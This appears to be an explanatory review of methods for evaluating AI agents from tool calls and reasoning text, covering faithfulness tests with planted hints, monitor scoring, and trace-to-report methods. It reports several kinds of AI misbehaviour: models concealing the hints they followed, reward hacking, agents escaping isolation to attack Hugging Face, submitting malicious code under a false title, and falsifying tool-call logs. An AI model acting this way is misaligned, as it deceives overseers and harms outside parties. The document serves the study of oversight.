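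In the order-118 run, the model wrote that the refund goes to the original card and then issued store credit. It may have intended to refund the card and made a mistake when it wrote the argument. In that case, the text sincerely stated its intention but still misdescribed the refund. Or something else, such as an example in the tool's instructions, may have led the model to choose store credit, and the text did not reflect that influence. The trace would look the same in both cases.

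Text can also be accurate without being faithful. Suppose the model wrote, "The order hasn't shipped, so I'll cancel it." The order had not shipped, but the model might have cancelled it anyway. Statements about the environment and statements about causes therefore need different checks:

| Statement the model might write | Subject | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "Order 118 has not shipped" | Environment | Compare it with the result of `get_order` |
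| "The refund goes to the original card" | Environment | Compare it with the argument passed to `refund` and the final state |
| "I'm cancelling because it hasn't shipped" | Cause of an action | Restart several times from the same point, with the order marked as shipped |

An evaluator can do the first two checks with the trace and a snapshot of the state, but the last requires an experiment.

Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which reasoning text can be unfaithful, and each needs its own test. First, a model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by introducing something that could sway the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Second, a model may need to write text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by cutting or corrupting the text and checking whether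 the answer gets worse. Third, the exact wording may encode information that readers can't see. Researchers test for this by rewording the text while keeping its meaning and checking whether performance drops.

### Planting an influence

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions. He first recorded a model's answer to each question, then asked the question again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. He counted the model as influenced only if it changed its answer to the one in the hint. The result is

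faithfulness rate = influenced runs in which the model acknowledged the hint / all influenced runs

Questions that the model would have answered the same way without the hint do not count, because there was no influence to acknowledge.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and, by Young's account, found that features such as a suggested answer swayed models that never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning text in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The answer depended on the text much less on some tasks than on others. Rewording the text hardly changed accuracy, so there was little sign that the exact wording carried hidden information.

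These early studies used models without special training in reasoning. Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted influences significantly more often than other models. But the rates could still be low. Young reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint and found that, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

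Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, his criteria for acknowledgement were broader, and the model may have changed between the studies, so faithfulness rates from different tests are hard to compare.

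The method of labelling also matters. Young scored 10,276 influenced runs in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text presented the answer as depending on the hint. The second method searched the text for telltale phrases, such as a reference to the professor, and sent only the runs without such phrases to a panel of three judges.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the Claude judge | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
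|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed previous answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The expert's opinion was the hint models acknowledged most often according to the phrase search, but among those they acknowledged least according to the judge. This is probably because a model can mention the professor, work through the question and present the professor's answer as its own conclusion. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. Young did not check either method against human labels, so the table cannot show which is more accurate.

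Chance can also affect the results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for models giving different answers to the same input. Young ran each question once with each hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer by chance, the test would mark it as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. Repeating each question with and without the hint would show how often this happens.

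Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer a user would read. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out much of the reasoning anyway. In both cases, an evaluator who has only the final answer will miss many influences that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

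### When a model has to reason in words

Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks limit how much a model can leave out of its reasoning text. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes each piece of text through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer cannot return to an earlier layer unless the model writes it down and reads it back. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the reasoning text, which works as the model's memory. Models learn mostly from human writing, so by default people can understand this text.

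On easier tasks, models may reason in words out of habit, and Korbak and colleagues consider such reasoning less dependable. Even on a hard task, the text may leave out some of the relevant reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues tested the argument on Google's Gemini models in 2025, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on 11 models from six families. They added either a simple or a complex hint to questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the question's metadata. A complex hint required a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters of the alphabet numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, and the hinted answer is C.

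Their measure is

Δ = share of questions where the model followed the hint without mentioning it − share where it chose that answer with no hint

Subtracting the second share corrects for wrong answers the model would have given anyway. With simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, Δ fell close to zero for most models, including GPT-5.5 at 0.05. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, though it received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but almost always showed the calculation.

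These results fit the argument, but a model may also have ignored a complex hint because reasoning about the hint made the model less likely to follow it. The experiment cannot distinguish this from an inability to do the calculation without writing it out. Dhoot and colleagues also do not report whether the reasoning text from the commercial models was raw or summarised. If a summary left out a mention of the hint, the test would have counted the omission against the model.

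Models seem to have written out their steps partly from habit and partly because they needed to. Dhoot and colleagues tried five kinds of complex hint and measured how much accuracy each model lost when it had to decode them without reasoning text. Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12 percentage points on multiplying large numbers, while GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56. Even when models could decode a hint silently, they usually wrote out the steps. The rate at which models followed a complex hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any model or kind of hint.

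Training can change how often a model conceals its use of hints. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-3 on simple hints. After training on example answers, the model followed 19% of the hints and concealed this in 43% of those cases, after a correction for chance. After training on preferences between answers, it followed fewer hints (15%) but concealed this more often (57%). The later version often reworked its reasoning until it reached the hinted answer, then presented the answer as its own.

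The necessity argument also weakens as models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without reasoning text than earlier models could. Astra also writes less reasoning text than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often writes none or almost none. Comparing texts of equal length removes most, but not all, of the difference in how informative the two models' reasoning is. In one set of health questions, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers cited the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the final message can sometimes disclose what the reasoning leaves out.

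Many decisions in an agent's run are also easy. Choosing between `original card` and `store credit` doesn't take a long chain of reasoning, so the necessity argument is a weak reason to expect the text to show why the agent chose as it did. The argument is stronger for a decision that depends on combining many earlier results.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

A planted hint tests whether a model discloses one particular influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what it will do next. They gave 18 models cases such as a description of a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the decision in a similar case, in which at most two details differed. They did this once without the explanation and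 once with it. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is the share of errors it removes, 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning text instead of explanations written for a user. This result is good evidence that reasoning text contains information about how models decide. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%.

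The information in a model's explanation need not come from its knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other four families. A model's own explanations were consistently better, but another model given only the case and the decision could supply about nine-tenths of the benefit. *From Plausible to Actionable* is more sceptical and describes genuine introspection as an unlikely source of explanations.

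Explanations can also seriously mislead observers even when they improve predictions on average. Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, although an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would not.

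Mayne and colleagues' positive results are compatible with the failures with planted hints, because reasoning text can improve predictions across thousands of ordinary decisions and still omit the influence that mattered in one of them. A model's statement that it followed an instruction on a web page is a useful lead to check against the observations. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the instruction had no effect, particularly if the decision was easy. Nobody has shown that the gains in prediction carry over to long runs with tools. The main experiment covered only choices between two answers, where a model had no obvious reason to misreport its reasoning.

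### Who can read the text

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI often return only a summary of the reasoning text, or nothing, so outside evaluators cannot run these tests on the raw text. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the full text: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments, and judge that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide only part of what they recommend.

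Even specialist evaluators cannot always read a model's reasoning. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing, but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model, GPT-5.5. The evaluation group METR had more access in a pilot study of risks, for which developers gave it the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms.

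Publishing all reasoning text would make it easier to study, but Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way. They worry that public scrutiny would push developers to train models to write reasoning that looks safe, which could make the text less faithful.

Even raw reasoning text can be hard to use. When OpenAI published reasoning from a case of agent misconduct, it added plain-language interpretations, presumably because the original was hard to follow. A summary may omit something the model wrote, so evaluators should record whether they read raw text or a summary, and avoid ranking models on faithfulness when the kind of text differs between them.

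*Gaming the Judge* found that changing only an agent's reasoning text, with its actions and observations fixed, can change an LLM judge's verdict. When the judge is deciding whether the task succeeded, it is safer to give it the tool calls, observations and final state without the reasoning text. The evaluator can still use that text for separate questions, such as whether the agent suspected a faulty tool.

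## Scoring the same runs from actions, from reasoning text and from both

The most direct way to compare actions and reasoning text as evidence is to give graders different parts of the same runs and count what each grader detects. In most studies that do this, the graders are language models, which researchers call monitors.

### Three kinds of test

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a widely used set of such tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can infer some fact about a model's behaviour from its reasoning text. It is a looser requirement than faithfulness, because text can give away what a model did without describing the computation behind it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, describe the three kinds of test:

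- **Intervention tests** change the input, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to say whether the change influenced the model's response.
- **Process tests** use problems that the model solved correctly. The monitor looks for a valid route to the solution.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask whether a run had some property that researchers have labelled from the model's actions or output. In one, a coding agent gets a task it cannot complete honestly, so passing the tests is evidence of cheating.

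Guan and colleagues gave monitors the reasoning text alone, the actions alone, or all the messages. In the order-118 run, a monitor given only the actions would have both the call that issued store credit and the message that contradicts it, if the final message counts as an action. A monitor given only the reasoning text would have a sentence about refunding the original card and nothing that contradicts it.

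### Combining hits and false alarms

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the basic form of the score as

score = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of runs the monitor flags among those that have the property. Specificity is the share it does not flag among those that lack the property. The monitors in this table are hypothetical.

| Hypothetical monitor | Flags in 100 runs with cheating | Flags in 100 honest runs | Score |
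|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the actions | 60 | 5 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 |
| Reads the reasoning text too | 80 | 10 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Flags every run | 100 | 100 | 1.00 × 0.00 = 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

Multiplying the two rates stops a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything. It also means that guessing scores 0.25, compared with 0.5 under AUROC.

The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is. If 100 runs in 100,000 involve cheating, the monitor that reads only actions catches 60 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms. The monitor that also reads the reasoning text catches 80 and raises 9,990 false alarms. A company that investigates every alarm might reasonably prefer the actions-only monitor, despite its lower score.

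Papers also report different scores. For outcome-property tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports the square root of the product, which would turn 0.57 and 0.72 into 0.75 and 0.85. For process tests, it reports only sensitivity. Those tests include only correct answers, so they contain no runs that a monitor should leave unflagged.

### Answers the model would have given anyway

In intervention tests, as in faithfulness tests, a model might have given the hinted answer without the hint. Guan and colleagues therefore adjust the sensitivity. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs with the hint that give the hinted answer, *p*₀ the share without the hint that do, and *s* the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags in the runs with the hint. Then, as long as *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀,

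*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁  and  adjusted sensitivity = min(1, *s* / *R*)

*R* is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint must have caused. The full score is the adjusted sensitivity times the geometric mean of two specificities, one for runs without the hint and one for runs where the model received the hint but did not give the hinted answer.

Fu and colleagues prove that the adjusted sensitivity is an upper limit on what the monitor detected. They also derive a lower limit:

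max(0, (*s* + *R* − 1) / *R*)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 50 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. The hint then caused at least 30 of the 50, so *R* is 0.6. If a monitor flags 30 of the 50, its adjusted sensitivity is 1, which assumes that it flagged exactly the 30 answers the hint caused. But 20 of its flags might have fallen on answers the model would have given anyway. The monitor would then have missed two-thirds of the answers the hint caused, even though its adjusted sensitivity is still 1. The lower limit is therefore 10 out of 30, or 0.33.

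The gap between the upper and lower limits can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe in their reasoning how hints affected them, which generally raised the scores based on both limits. But on one set of logic questions, the small model Qwen3.5-4B's score rose by 12.45 points when based on the upper limit and fell by 6.22 when based on the lower. More runs would not necessarily resolve this, because the gap remains even with unlimited data. It closes only when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so a good test would use hints towards answers that the model almost never chooses on its own.

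### What monitors detect from each record

Early evidence favoured adding reasoning text. Baker and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in coding agents, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to Fu and colleagues, monitors with access to the reasoning text detected reward hacking more effectively than monitors with only the actions and outputs. This is plausible because a stated plan to alter a test can be easier to notice than one altered test among hundreds of edited lines.

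A newer paper, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026), compared scores from actions, from reasoning text and from both. It used eight tasks based on MonitorBench, a later set of tests, to study looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing it down. Each input contained either the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, or an extra condition that should affect the answer. On the three tasks with an extra condition, adding loops significantly lowered the scores from actions but hardly changed the scores from reasoning text.

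Three details limit what these results show about agents. The tasks are question answering, so the "action" is the model's response rather than a series of tool calls. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would get full marks. The paper also describes the action-only monitor as receiving the reasoning text, which would make it the same as the monitor with all messages. This is probably an error in the description, but it is worth checking before reusing the numbers.

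When the answer in an intervention test is a single letter, a monitor without the reasoning has almost nothing to work with, so the comparison favours the reasoning text from the start. In an outcome-property test, researchers establish the truth from the actions or the output, so those must contain the evidence. If a monitor that reads only the actions misses the cheating, it has misread them, and a better monitor, or a fixed rule of the kind AgentLTL uses, might find what it missed.

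The reference labels can also be wrong. If an agent finds an honest solution to a coding task that researchers thought impossible, the test labels the run as cheating and penalises any monitor that clears it.

Other recent work uses the tests to compare models instead of records. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, monitors read the reasoning of 12 models without their final answers. Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the related model Gemma, even though it wrote less reasoning. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one released outcome-property test, so there was nothing to detect. These comparisons can help a developer choose a model, but they don't measure what a monitor gains from reading reasoning text as well as actions.

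High scores on these tests may not carry over to harder cases. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* argues that current models already score so near the top of existing tests that the tests can no longer separate good monitors from better ones. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks in which the reasoning is meant to omit or misrepresent what drove the behaviour. Language models and human reviewers often did no better than chance on them. Because the tasks were designed to be hard, the results don't measure how often reading the reasoning fails in ordinary use.

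### Turning a trace into a report

A monitor gives one verdict on a whole run. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, instead convert the trace into a structured report that a person can check step by step. A language model first splits the user's goal into requirements, such as "order 118 is cancelled" and "the refund goes to the original card". For each requirement at each step, the report then records three yes-or-no values:

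- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own reflections or tool inputs support it
- whether a tool result or other feedback from the environment supports it

The language model proposes these values and must point to the trace entry that justifies each one. Ordinary code discards any proposal with a missing or unsuitable pointer, then labels the combination of values. For example, if the agent treats a requirement as settled without any support, the label is "Ungrounded". If a tool result settles the requirement but the agent doesn't act on it, the label is "Missed External Evidence".

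Because the method uses reasoning text as well as actions, it can inherit errors from that text. In the order-118 run, it would probably count the agent's own sentence about the original card as the only support for the refund requirement. The label would then be "Self Grounded", which Vineis and colleagues class as agreement between behaviour and evidence, even though the customer received store credit. They state that the method does not judge whether the agent's answer is right. An evaluator who wants to detect false reports should rely on the column for tool results.

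To test the reports, human annotators read 32 traces and filled in the same structure by hand. The measure of fidelity is

fidelity = reference entries that the report reproduces correctly / all reference entries

where an entry is one requirement at one step. The baseline was the same language model, prompted to write the whole report at once.

| Source of the traces | Step-by-step method | Single prompt |
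|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning and tool calls | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act agent, which plans, acts and reflects | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL, a public collection of traces | 0.644 | 0.046 |
| All | 0.816 | 0.061 |

The method did worst on TRAIL, whose traces contain mostly the agent's internal reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools. We would expect this if a reliable report needs recorded actions, but there were only eight TRAIL traces and they came from a different agent.

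Both versions used the same model, trace, list of requirements and format, and each had up to 20 attempts to produce a report. But the single prompt had to cover a long trace in one go, while the method worked through it a step at a time and then checked the results, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from the checks and how much from dividing up the work.

The scoring is also strict, since an entry counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong, including the pointer to the evidence. A report that gets every yes-or-no value right but cites the wrong line of the trace each time would have a fidelity of 0. The baseline's score of 0.061 therefore does not mean that 94% of what it reported was false. However, the formula does not penalize a report for inventing requirements.

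A second result suggests that the baseline reports were much better than their fidelity score of 0.061 implies. Vineis and colleagues had the same language model turn both kinds of report into prose, using only the contents of each report. Human readers judged 87% of the narratives from single-prompt reports at least partly faithful to the trace, compared with 100% of those from step-by-step reports. When a model summarised the raw trace directly, the figure was 48%. Each percentage is based on 23 to 32 narratives. The results support organising a trace before explaining it, but they suggest a much smaller advantage for the full method than the fidelity scores do.

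A language model that grades summaries can also overrate fluent ones. People rated 22% of the direct summaries positively for overall quality, while an LLM judge rated 83% positively.

### Actions and motives in a real incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

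METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text. Its findings rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Evidence | How METR obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Transcripts containing the board's address | Text search |
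| They posted over 70,000 messages and files | Contents of the board | Text patterns and decoding |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts, including reasoning | A language model labelled them |
| 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour showed interest in the scorer | Apparent reasons in the transcripts | A language model tagged them |

The first two findings are close to plain counts of actions, and METR could check how complete those counts were. In a random sample of 100 messages, it found the tool call that had written the message in 93 cases and identified the likely agent in another six.

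The figure of 700 also concerns what the agents did, but it depends on a model's judgement of what counts as taking part. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to make that judgement because most of the transcripts were too long for people to read.

The finding about motive is the least secure. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. But 89 of the same 100 agents were also tagged as interested in solutions or in records of other runs. When the model had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other runs for about 30. METR considers those two motives hard to tell apart and did not have time to inspect the tags in detail.

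The reasoning text was still valuable because it explained why agents that already had the answer attacked another company. A log of calls alone would have shown no reason for the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. Instead they spent days on elaborate projects because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, although OpenAI's setup included no such check.

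The evidence for that belief came from recorded actions as well as reasoning text, because agents also described the supposed check in messages to one another. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer that only other agents could use. That behaviour would be hard to explain if each agent had wanted only the answer to its own task.

Actions can also be better evidence of deception than any stated motive. One agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a title that described it as diagnostics. The mismatch is visible without reading the agent's reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the transcript, failed to say clearly that this was deceptive, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5%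 of the agents, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

The case also suggests that a log of actions is not always the safer record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool-call records that agents had falsified. In one, the logged command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" because the command never ran. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, though it notes that subtler ones would be harder to detect. In the "SPOOFTEST" example, the agent's reasoning confirmed that the result was fake, and a search for agents manipulating their reasoning text to fool the scorer found no evidence of it. Correcting a count of the logged calls would have required the reasoning text or a log that the agents could not alter.

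This kind of work is expensive. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. Outsiders also cannot fully check the conclusions about motive, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty extracts of raw reasoning and METR had to paraphrase the rest.

### Matching the question to the record

An evaluator can answer the first three questions in the table below for order 118 without any reasoning text. To answer the fourth, why the agent chose store credit, the evaluator needs both the text and reruns.

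| Question | Record that can answer it | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was done? | Tool calls, results and snapshots of the state, stored where the agent cannot alter them | Low per run once a parser exists; snapshots add storage | Counting calls that never ran; missing side effects; a parser that misreads one agent's style; falsified entries |
| Was it allowed? | The same record, with the agent's instructions and permissions | People have to write and check the rules | Missing or mistaken rules; approving a correct final state that the agent reached by a forbidden route |
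| Is the agent's report true? | The final message, compared with tool results and the state | Low for names and numbers; higher for open-ended claims, which need a judge or a person | Rejecting a valid calculation or rewording; accepting a fluent account that nothing in the log supports |
| Why was it done? | Reasoning text and messages for possible explanations; repeated reruns to test them | High: access to raw text, long reading and many reruns | Mistaking a justification for a cause; treating silence as proof that something had no influence; adopting the agent's own viewpoint |
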